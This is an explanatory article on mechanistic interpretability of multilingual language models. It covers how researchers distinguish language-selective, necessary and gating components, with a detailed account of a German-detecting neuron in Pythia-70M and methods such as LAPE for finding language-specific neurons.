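# Language-specific and context-gated components in multilingual language models

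## What would it mean for part of a model to work only in one language?

A multilingual language model is one neural network that predicts text in many languages. The same weights process all text, and the training procedure does not specify how the work is divided among them. A component might serve all languages alike, or it might matter only for German, or only for code in a programming language such as Go. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, have reported many "language-specific" components, but they have not always meant the same thing by the phrase. Distinguishing these meanings resolves part of their disagreement.

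### From tokens to predictions

Almost all of these models are transformers, which process text as tokens. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The splits can look arbitrary. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token when it follows a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" when it doesn't.

For every token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector and adds to it. Leaving normalization steps aside, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at each layer as a plain sum:

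new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, so a head at the word "Peace" can fetch the fact that "Nobel" came just before. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) handles each position separately, and its hidden layer contains the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function to produce its activation on that token. The simplest such function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

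After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The vector a neuron adds to the stream can affect the prediction directly, by raising some logits, such as those of common German words, or indirectly, by changing what later heads and neurons compute. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) measured the two effects separately for a German-detecting neuron in a small model and found both.

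### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure of a language model is cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss for the whole text is the average of these values. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model does about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 7 tokens each time.

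Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, adding to the loss multiplies the perplexity, so the same damage can sound mild or dramatic depending on which one a researcher reports. A 10% rise from a loss of 3 nats is a 35% rise in perplexity. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) set to zero the 1% of Qwen2.5-7B's parameters that ranked as most important across languages. Perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, and the loss rose from 1.9 to 15.1 nats. The model was left useless by either measure. Choosing evenly from its whole vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens would have given a perplexity of only 150,000.

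### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One early-layer neuron that Gurnee and colleagues examined fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated word sequences.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features (recognizable properties of the input) than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in tiny networks, for instance with five features in two dimensions. If the five features' directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbors are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present, a readout along its own direction gives 1, and a readout along a neighboring direction gives 0.31 even though the neighboring feature is absent. This is called interference, and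 a ReLU with a small negative bias can filter it out. But when two features that are not neighbors appear together, the readout for each is only 0.19, while the readout for the absent feature between them is 0.62. Superposition works only if such overlaps are rare, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives sparsity (few features present on any one input) and some tolerance for error as its conditions.

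Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Language is a plausible exception to the sharing of neurons. If a text is French, that fact applies to nearly every token and is relevant to nearly every prediction, so Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that a model might dedicate a whole neuron to it to avoid interference. They found context neurons, which are active on nearly all tokens of one kind of text. One is active on the keyword "return" in Go code but inactive on it in other programming languages. Proving that a neuron responds to only one thing is harder. Their French neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French, and any random sample could miss a sufficiently rare second trigger.

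### Active, needed, or switching something else on

Suppose a neuron is active almost only on German text. People who call it a German neuron may be making any of three claims.

Saying that a component works only in German may mean that it is selective, or more active in German than in other languages. Testing this only requires measuring activations. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) divide a neuron's average activation in one domain by the sum of its averages over all the domains they test. They test four domains (English, Spanish, Chinese and code), so a share of 0.25 means no preference, and they treat any share above 0.60 as a strong preference.

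Or they may mean that the component is necessary. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the fraction of performance the model loses when the component is removed. They measure specificity separately, by taking the effect on the behavior of interest as a share of the effects on all behaviors tested. A component needed only for German has to score high on both.

Gating is a claim about how the component relates to other components. A gate's activity determines whether another computation runs, for example one that completes a stock German phrase. (The "gated" MLP blocks in many recent models are something else. There the word refers to a multiplication built into every neuron.)

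A neuron can be selective for one language without the model needing it to process that language. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that separated German from English well at some point in a small model's training. When they removed these neurons one at a time, most of the removals had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, found much the same with sets of neurons. They removed the neurons that LAPE, a score based on how often a neuron fires in each language, had assigned to Vietnamese. Accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test went from 37.2% to 38.3%, while removing an equal number of random neurons lowered it to 36.0%. Removing a different set, chosen by its contribution to the model's outputs, lowered it to 22.3%, no better than guessing among four answers. But this also lowered English accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2%, so the model needed those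 neurons for English too.

### A toy gate

Gating is harder to establish than selectivity or necessity. Let n = 1 when the text so far ends with the start of a particular word sequence common in German, and 0 otherwise. Let g = 1 when the text is German, and 0 otherwise. One neuron computes ReLU(n + g − 1.5) and raises the logit of the word that completes the sequence. Another computes 0.5g, which gives German words the same boost whatever n is.

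| | Gated neuron, g = 0 | Gated neuron, g = 1 | Additive neuron, g = 0 | Additive neuron, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| n = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Fixing g at 0 ablates the German signal. On German text that contains the sequence, both the gated and the additive neuron then fall from 0.5 to 0. German predictions get worse and English ones don't change, so the component that supplies g looks both selective and necessary under either wiring. Distinguishing the two wirings requires the rest of the table. Switching g on adds 0.5 to the additive neuron whether n is 0 or 1, but it adds 0.5 to the gated neuron only when n = 1. The interaction is the difference between the effect of g at n = 1 and its effect at n = 0, which is 0.5 for the gated neuron and zero for the additive one.

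Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply related logic to real circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out one computation. They distinguish AND gates, which need all their inputs, from ADDER gates, which sum them. Removing one input impairs both kinds of gate. Removing a second impairs an ADDER gate further but has little added effect on an AND gate, which has already failed. The connections they had sorted into these classes in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, followed this pattern on a task about who receives an object in an English sentence.

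Gating can be a matter of degree, and real gates may be less clear-cut than the toy example. The bias sets how strict the neuron is. At −1.5, it needs both inputs to activate. At −0.5, it outputs 0.5 for either input alone and 1.5 for both, so it acts partly as a gate and partly as a sum. At zero, it just adds its inputs.

The unit of measurement can also make a component look gated when it isn't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If some other component has already made the right word fairly likely when n = 1, a purely additive German boost will look larger there, and measured probabilities will show an interaction. Loss can also mislead, because it flattens out once the right word is the top guess. Logit differences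 are the better measure here.

### What probing, ablation and patching can show

Probing tests whether activations carry information such as the language of a text, by training a simple classifier, the probe, to predict a label like "German" from them. A probe limited to one neuron amounts to a threshold on that neuron, which is how Gurnee and colleagues found theirs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that any later computation uses it. The probe may also have picked up something merely correlated with the label, or fitted noise, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels for comparison. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) could recover language identity at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. At the first, middle and last layers, 98 or 99% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences lay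 closest to the average position of their own language. They take this as initial evidence that the model uses the information, which is a stronger conclusion than the method supports. Armstrong and colleagues could predict the academic subject of a question from activations with over 85% accuracy, yet none of 939,008 neurons passed their selectivity threshold for any subject. Removing the most subject-selective neurons did at most 2.4 times as much damage to the matching subject as to the others, whereas for languages and code the ratio was at least 37.

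Ablation replaces a component's activation with a fixed value and measures how much worse the model performs. Researchers often use an average activation as the fixed value, because zero has no special meaning in the network. Quirke and colleagues used each neuron's average on English text, which removes the German signal but keeps any constant that later layers rely on. Removing any large set of neurons tends to do some harm, so the baseline should be the model's performance with an equal number of random neurons ablated. If performance drops well below that baseline, the model needed the component on the texts tested. The drop alone is not enough to determine what the component was for or to distinguish a gate from a sum. A small drop is also ambiguous, because other components sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups restored about 70% of the missing component's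 contribution.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" shows which components deal with the landmark. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt keeps the landmark and the fact the same, so it shows which components hold the language. Copying activations from a run that shows a behavior into a run that doesn't tests whether they are sufficient to produce it, and copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. The two tests give different results at an AND gate. In the toy example, copying g = 1 into an English run does nothing if n is 0 there, but removing g from the German run breaks the prediction. Patching g alone, n alone and then both together fills in the whole truth table, which neither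 probing nor a single ablation can do. The results still hold only for the kinds of prompts compared. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that they can also change with the metric and with how researchers corrupt the input, and gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model outside its normal range of behavior.

### Separate modules or a shared core

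One of two opposing views of multilingual models is that each language has its own module, a set of components that is active in that language, necessary for it and of little use to any other. Armstrong and colleagues' results for English, Spanish, Chinese and code come close to this. The 2% of neurons most selective for each domain hardly overlap with those for the other domains, and nearly all the damage from removing them is to the matching domain. The researchers suggest that training produced this separation because these kinds of text share few tokens, so learning Chinese leaves the weights used for English largely unchanged.

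The other view is that the model has one shared core. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarizes work that describes three stages: the model maps the input language into a common space of concepts, processes the concepts there, and maps the result into the output language. Language-specific parts would then sit mostly in the first and last stages. Supporters of this view disagree about the middle stage. Martins and Dunn recount that some think the model in effect works in English there, while others think the concepts belong to no language and merely lean toward English because the training data did.

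If each language had its own module, removing the German parts should hurt German and little else, whereas if languages shared a core, some removals should hurt all of them at once. Cui and colleagues saw both effects. Zeroing the parameters that mattered across languages wrecked the model, while zeroing those that mattered mainly for one language did more selective harm. They concluded that the model is a mixture of the two. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which studies the geometry of language representations, likewise describes them as "neither fully independent nor fully entangled". Gates could produce such a mixture by letting some parts of the common machinery run only when the signal for a particular language is on.

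## How does a single neuron control German predictions in a small model?

The most thoroughly studied case of language gating, from 2023, involves one neuron in Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia models so that others could study how training shapes a network. It trained them all on the Pile, a public dataset that is mostly English, and published snapshots of each model from many points in training. Researchers could therefore study both what the neuron does in the finished model and how it developed that function.

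### Context neurons in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that track any of more than 100 properties of text. For each property, they trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that can use at most k neurons, and reduced k from 256 to 1. To find neurons that track natural languages, they averaged each neuron's activation over passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament and trained probes to predict each passage's language from these averages.

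A neuron that fires only on French nouns will have a high average activation on French passages, so averages don't show which tokens a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared a neuron's activations on the same token in different kinds of text, and found that their Go neuron is active on "return" only in Go code. They think one role of context neurons is to distinguish the uses of a shared token. However, these neurons match human categories only loosely. The French neuron also responds to French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments.

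They then fixed single neurons at zero. In Pythia-70M, removing one French neuron this way raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one about 524,000, so a single neuron is a 44 times smaller share of the large model, and removing it had an effect 40 times smaller. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results are consistent with larger models spreading the same function over more neurons. This could happen through what Gurnee and colleagues call neuron splitting. Where a small model has one neuron for text in capital letters, a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in Python code and for online posts that use capitals to convey shouting.

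### Detecting German

Quirke and colleagues studied German in Pythia-70M. The neuron they found, L3N669, is neuron 669 in layer 3. Layers are numbered from 0, so this is the fourth of six layers.

They also used the European Parliament proceedings in German and English. The two texts cover similar subjects, so a neuron that merely responded to politics would not be mistaken for a German detector. For each neuron in the model, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English. They used 16,000 of these to find the threshold that best separated the two languages and tested it on the other 4,000.

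The probe's score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of activations it classed as German that came from German text) and recall (the share of German activations it classed correctly). L3N669 reached 0.97. If precision and recall are equal, that means the probe missed about 60 of 2,000 German activations and classed about 60 of 2,000 English ones as German. A probe that labeled everything German would score 0.67.

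How can a neuron tell that a text is German when the current token is "in", which is a word in both languages? Attention heads have to bring in evidence from the surrounding text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how this happens in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six heads in that layer spread their attention broadly over the preceding text. For each head,

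attention to token i = (position weight × content weight of token i) / (sum of these products over all tokens)

The denominator is a nuisance, because it makes each token's influence depend on all the others. But if a head attends broadly and its scores depend only weakly on content, the sum runs over so many tokens that it stays fairly stable within one kind of text. Gibson replaced it with a constant measured on a single calibration text. The combined input from the six heads to a neuron then becomes approximately a weighted sum:

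input from context ≈ Σ (position weight of token i) × (fixed contribution of that token to the neuron)

Given that constant, the fixed contributions can be calculated from the model's weights, so Gibson could list them for the whole vocabulary. One neuron separates Commonwealth from American English, with tokens such as "London", "favour" and "centre" at one end of its list and "Texas", "favor" and "center" at the other. A German detector could work the same way, by adding up small pieces of evidence from many earlier tokens. However, L3N669 is deeper in its own model, where earlier layers have already transformed the tokens, so its inputs are probably less tidy.

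### Separating direct and indirect effects

In the finished model, fixing L3N669 at its average value on English text raises the loss on German text by more than 10%. This total effect combines the direct effect of the neuron's own vector with the indirect effect of later layers responding to that vector.

To separate the two, Quirke and colleagues followed a method from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*. It needs four runs on the same German text:

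1. In the intact run, the model processes the text normally, and the researchers cache (save) the outputs of all the layers after the neuron.
2. In the ablated run, they fix the neuron at its English average and let the later layers respond. They cache those layers' outputs again. The rise in loss is the total effect.
3. To get the direct effect, they ablate the neuron but patch in the later layers' outputs from the intact run. Those layers now behave as though nothing had happened, so only the change in the neuron's own vector can alter the prediction.
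4. To get the indirect effect, they leave the neuron alone but patch in the later layers' outputs from the ablated run. The neuron's own vector still reaches the output, and the later layers behave as though the text were not German.

Suppose the next token has only two candidates and the right one leads by 4 logits, with 1 coming from the neuron's own vector and 3 from later layers that respond to the neuron.

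| Run | Neuron's own vector | Later layers | Lead in logits | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | German | intact | 4 | 0.018 | – |
| Direct effect | ablated | intact (patched) | 3 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| Indirect effect | German | ablated (patched) | 1 | 0.313 | 0.295 |
| Total effect | ablated | ablated | 0 | 0.693 | 0.675 |

The two effects reduce the right token's lead by 1 and 3 logits separately and by 4 logits together, so they add up exactly in logits. Their separate increases in loss sum to only 0.325, less than half of the total increase, because the loss barely changes while the right token is still far ahead. Quirke and colleagues report their effects as losses, so the direct and indirect figures are not shares of a total.

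Indirect effects can also offset part of the direct effect. When McGrath and colleagues ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, which made the total effect smaller than the direct effect. Ablating the German neuron raised the loss both directly and indirectly, so on balance the later layers depended on the neuron and did not compensate for its absence.

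### Common words and German trigrams

Quirke and colleagues measured the neuron's direct effect by multiplying its output vector by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The result shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each vocabulary token's logit, and it depends only on the model's weights. They compared 188 tokens that are frequent in the German proceedings with 188 that are frequent in the English ones, leaving out tokens frequent in both. The neuron strongly raises the logits of the German tokens and hardly changes those of the English ones. This direct effect is additive, since it raises the logit of a common German word by the same amount whatever came just before.

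To study the indirect effect, they searched German text for common trigrams (sequences of three tokens) that the model could complete but predicted much worse when the later layers lost the neuron's signal. They kept a trigram only if the model predicted it well with the neuron intact, ablation raised the loss a lot, and more of the rise came through the indirect route than the direct one. Then they tested each candidate after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens. These tokens show that the text is German but give little other help, so a correct prediction has to come from the trigram itself. The final set had 189 trigrams.

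In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on these trigrams, and this increase comes through the neuron's effect on later layers. Quirke and colleagues conclude that those layers detect German n-grams (sequences of n tokens) and predict their continuations only when L3N669, the German neuron, is active. They call this a contextual n-gram circuit. They note that although the gate is a single neuron, the n-gram detectors it controls do not correspond to single neurons.

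A gate would produce these results, but an additive component could produce some of them too. In the earlier toy gate, the trigram test corresponds to holding n at 1 and switching g off. If a neuron in the last layer read the German signal and made typical German word endings more likely regardless of the preceding tokens, ablating L3N669 would also do damage through the later layers. The effect sizes favor a gate, since ablation raises the loss by a little over 10% on German text in general and by over 100% on the trigrams. But the researchers chose trigrams that were sensitive to the neuron and already had a low loss, and a low starting loss makes any increase larger in percentage terms. The selection also builds in the finding that the indirect effect dominates. A cleaner test would switch the neuron on in English text, with and without a trigram, and compare the logits. Quirke and colleagues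 acknowledge that they cherry-picked the trigrams, make no claim about n-grams in general, and leave open whether the neuron takes part in other circuits.

### How the gate formed during training

Pythia's published snapshots are more closely spaced early in training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) counts 154 of them between step 0 and step 143,000, with 20 before step 10,000. Quirke and colleagues give checkpoint numbers instead of steps. If they numbered the snapshots in order from 0, the history is as follows.

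| Checkpoint | Training step | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | Predictions of English, German and the trigrams are improving sharply, and many German neurons appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 15 | 5,000 | Most other German neurons have lost the role |
| 20 | 10,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97, and the trigrams are starting to depend on it |
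| 100 | 90,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

The model learned to predict the trigrams before L3N669 gated them. Its predictions of almost all of them improved together around checkpoint 10 and got only marginally better afterward. L3N669 became a good German detector soon after that, but ablating it had almost no effect on the trigram predictions until about checkpoint 30. The effect then grew slowly over the rest of training. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning a circuit that training assembles from parts that already work independently.

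This complicates the quantization model, a theory of training which holds that a model's abilities break down into pieces, each learned in a short burst. The detector and the trigrams fit that description, but joining them took tens of thousands of steps. Quirke and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the theory. They also suspect that the early burst was partly due to Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, an opening phase in which the optimizer gradually increases the size of its updates. In the abstract of the workshop version, they describe the neuron itself as forming gradually too, but in the full paper they place most of its formation in the early burst.

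At first, L3N669 was one of many neurons that detected German. The 229 German detectors mentioned earlier, which each reached an F1 above 0.85 at some checkpoint, are about 2% of the model's neurons. Most detected German only briefly. Why would training produce so many when removing most of them makes no noticeable difference?

One possible answer is that many neurons learn to tell German from English early in training, when the distinction is most useful. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia models at first learn almost entirely the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, which differ greatly between the two languages. Quirke and colleagues removed the German neurons one at a time, so the lack of any effect may not count against this explanation. If dozens of neurons carried the same signal, losing one would do little harm. Later layers might also compensate for the loss. Rushing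 and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, saw this across several model families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads, although the repair was partial and varied a lot. Removing all the early German neurons together would be a better test of whether the model used them.

Quirke and colleagues point out that temporary specialists also occur in image classifiers, where neurons selective for a single class of image form early and later disappear. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) describe something similar in BLOOM-560M, which, unlike Pythia, was designed to be multilingual. They trained probes to identify a text's language from the activations in each layer. At step 1,000 the probes worked well in every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dropped somewhat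 in the middle layers, but it was as high as before in the last layers. They interpret this as a sign that shared representations were replacing language-specific ones. But the probes used activations from whole layers, so the result does not show that single neurons lost their roles.

L3N669 has more in common with the neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which studies neurons that recur in separately trained copies of a model. These neurons tend to form early and last, and removing them harms the model substantially, while removing all the others has little effect. Pythia-70M began using the German signal late, though, and other work has also found that sensitivity to context develops late. Ge and colleagues trained a separate network to break Pythia-6.9B's activations down into recurring directions and match them across training snapshots. The context-sensitive directions mostly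 appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, well after those that respond to the previous token and roughly when Pythia-70M came to depend on L3N669. The comparison is loose, because these directions are not single neurons and Pythia-6.9B is about 100 times larger.

### Why form a gate that does not improve German predictions?

The model's predictions of the trigrams hardly improved while its dependence on the German neuron grew. Quirke and colleagues call this a mystery, but the toy model can explain part of it. If a trigram neuron computes ReLU(n − 0.5) early in training, with no input from the German signal, and ReLU(n + g − 1.5) late in training, the two formulas are identical in German text, where g is 1. Both give 0.5 when the trigram is present and 0 when it isn't. Moving from one to the other cannot improve German predictions, so we would expect the loss on the trigrams to stay flat.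 But ablating the German signal has no effect on the early neuron and silences the late one.

The two versions differ only when g is 0, so the gate can help only on text that is not German. Quirke and colleagues conjecture that it helps by reducing interference. A model has to recognize far more n-grams than it has neurons, so n-grams probably share neurons, and unrelated text can partly activate a detector. Suppose an English phrase gives n = 0.8. The ungated neuron outputs 0.3, which makes a German word ending more likely in an English sentence, while the gated neuron outputs 0. The gate doesn't help with the same partial match in German text, where both versions output 0.3.

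There is good reason to think that n-grams share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the model must avoid detecting another that is absent. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the model must detect both correctly, which is much harder with the kinds of nonlinear function that transformers use. Only one n-gram of a given length can end at any token, so n-grams of the same length cannot interfere simultaneously, which makes them unusually easy to pack into shared neurons.

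A context signal could make it even easier to pack several features into the same neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which represents both a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels. Because the two rarely appear together, a signal for the type of text is enough to show which feature a neuron represents at a given moment. A German neuron could likewise help distinguish German trigrams from English or code patterns that share the same neurons.

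This is still a conjecture. It predicts that forcing L3N669 on in English text would make the trigram detectors misfire and would raise the loss on English by more than the neuron's direct push toward German words does. The benefit of each gate would be small and spread over much text, so its absence from the overall loss curves is little evidence either way. Alternatively, because the gated and ungated versions are equivalent on German text, the weights could drift from one to the other without any benefit. In Pythia-1B, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds that features continue to change from detectors for particular tokens into detectors for whole grammatical categories after the model's accuracy has leveled off. That shows that a model can reorganize itself without a visible gain, but it doesn't explain why this one did.

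### How typical is the German neuron?

No direct replication or correction of the L3N669 circuit seems to have appeared since 2023. Later evidence bears on separate parts of the account, and the best of it concerns context neurons in general. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that started from different random weights. They looked for neurons whose activations correlated strongly with those of neurons in the other copies over 100 million tokens. In one copy of GPT-2 Medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this standard. These included many context neurons, several of which were active on all non-English text. Context neurons are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though the comparison did not test whether they gate anything.

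Those neurons also make the label "German" less certain, because Quirke and colleagues tested L3N669 only against English. A neuron that also responded to Dutch, or to any language other than English, could have had the same F1 score. L3N669's direct effect on common German words suggests a narrower role, but Dutch and German share many short tokens, and a comparison with English words alone cannot rule out a broader one. The evidence for the French neuron is stronger because Gurnee and colleagues compared it across several European languages.

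The larger worry is that the result may not hold in bigger models. If German follows the same pattern as French, removing one German neuron from a model with billions of parameters would do almost no harm. Several neurons might act together as the gate, or the model might handle German in some other way. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also reports that interventions on language neurons raise perplexity more in smaller models, and tentatively suggests that this is because smaller models keep language identity in fewer places. Single neurons can still be studied in larger models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through them in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which is more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M, and the neurons it lists for a language task include one that responds to particular Hindi tokens. Repeating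 the German experiment at that scale would probably require ablating neurons in groups, with a reliable way to decide which neurons belong in the group.

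## How do researchers find language-specific neurons and features?

Quirke and colleagues could remove the German neurons of Pythia-70M one at a time, but LLaMA-2 70B has about 2.29 million neurons, so testing each one separately is impractical. Researchers instead run text in several languages through a model, compute a score for every neuron, and keep the neurons with the most extreme scores. They usually then ablate the whole set as a check. The choice of score therefore largely determines which neurons researchers study, and different scores produce very different sets.

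### LAPE: how often a neuron fires

Much recent work uses or modifies language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run text in each language through the model. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese.
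2. For each neuron and each language k, compute the activation probability p(k), the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero.
3. Divide each p(k) by the sum of the neuron's probabilities over all the languages. The results, q(k), add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares: LAPE = −Σ q(k) ln q(k).
5. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out any that don't fire on some minimum share of tokens in at least one language.

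Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's firing is spread across languages. It is zero if the neuron fires in only one language and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron fires equally often in all of them. A neuron that fires on 60% of the tokens in one language and on 3%, 2% and 1% in three others has low entropy.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C | Language D | Total |
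|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Share of total | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 1 |
| Contribution to entropy | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.063 | 0.40 |

The score is about 0.40 nats. With equal probabilities, it would be ln 4, or about 1.39.

If all four probabilities are divided by ten, their shares stay the same, so the score is still 0.40, but the neuron is now inactive on 94% of the tokens even in language A. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nearly inactive neurons can get a low entropy trivially, which is why LAPE needs the minimum in step 5. Tang and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of all the activation probabilities in the model, which is 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. The original neuron exceeds this threshold in language A, but the weaker copy does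 not. LAPE also uses the threshold to assign neurons to languages, so a neuron that exceeds it in two languages belongs to both.

Because of its threshold, LAPE mainly finds context neurons. A neuron that fires only on French nouns, for example, would be silent on most French tokens, so it would fall below the threshold even though it is specific to French.

### Ranking texts, removing neurons and counting strong activations

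Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a language classifier. They took 500 short texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens in each text. To find French neurons, they ranked the 3,000 texts by each neuron's average activation and measured how high the French texts ranked.

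They scored each neuron by average precision. At each French text in the neuron's ranking, they calculated the share of texts up to and including that one that were French, then averaged these shares. For example, if the only two French texts rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. A neuron scores 1 if all 500 French texts rank first and about 0.09 if they all rank last. If its ranking is unrelated to language, it scores about 0.17, because a sixth of the texts are French.

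Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons, since a neuron that is inactive only in French also identifies French. LAPE misses such neurons because it selects for low entropy. If a neuron fires equally often in six languages and never in a seventh, its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, scored neurons by their effect rather than their activity. Their method, Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND), measures how far the output of a layer moves when a neuron is missing:

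importance of a neuron for a document = length of (layer output without the neuron − layer output with it)

A neuron counts as French if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every French document in the corpus. Removing an MLP neuron subtracts its output vector multiplied by its activation, so the researchers can calculate the importance of every neuron in a block from one pass. They also score the attention heads' weights, estimating the effect of removing them from how much the attention pattern would shift. In two 7-billion-parameter chat models, the method selected about 0.13% of all units.

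PLND comes closer to measuring necessity than LAPE does, but it measures only the change in one layer's output. Later layers might undo that change or be unaffected by it. CRANE instead selects neurons using their contribution to the model's final outputs. PLND's formula also doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that matters on every French document may matter just as much on every English one. The rule gets stricter as the corpus grows, because a single document can disqualify a neuron, and Zhao and colleagues used 180,000 documents for English but 20,000 each for Chinese, Spanish and Russian.

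In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) dropped the comparison between languages because, they argued, a neuron's LAPE score depends on which languages the researcher includes. They used Activation Probability 90p instead, which counts how often a neuron's activation exceeds the 90th percentile and selects the same number of top-ranked neurons for each language. They describe this percentile as coming from the overall distribution of activations, but their printed formula uses the neuron's own 90th percentile in the language concerned. Every neuron exceeds that threshold on about 10% of tokens, so the printed formula couldn't rank neurons.

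This kind of Hindi score needs only Hindi text, but a neuron that fires strongly in all languages ranks high in each. Tang and colleagues had tried a similar rule as a baseline. They selected neurons that fire on more than 95% of a language's tokens, and ablating those neurons showed no clear language-specific pattern.

### How many neurons, and for which languages?

LAPE selects about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B because it is set to pick 1% of the model's 2.29 million. How those neurons divide among the languages is more informative. The table's BLOOM counts are for the 7.1-billion-parameter version, and we summed them from the layer-by-layer figures that Tang and colleagues give. BLOOM's developers trained it on a much more even mix of languages than LLaMA-2.

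| Language | Share of LLaMA-2's training data | Neurons in LLaMA-2 70B | Share of BLOOM's training data | Neurons in BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 836 | 33.68% | 445 |
| French | 0.16% | 6,082 | 14.46% | 680 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 6,154 | 12.16% | 918 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 5,153 | 18.13% | 653 |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 5,216 | 0% | not tested |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 4,980 | 3.04% | 551 |
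| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6,106 | 1.39% | 2,823 |

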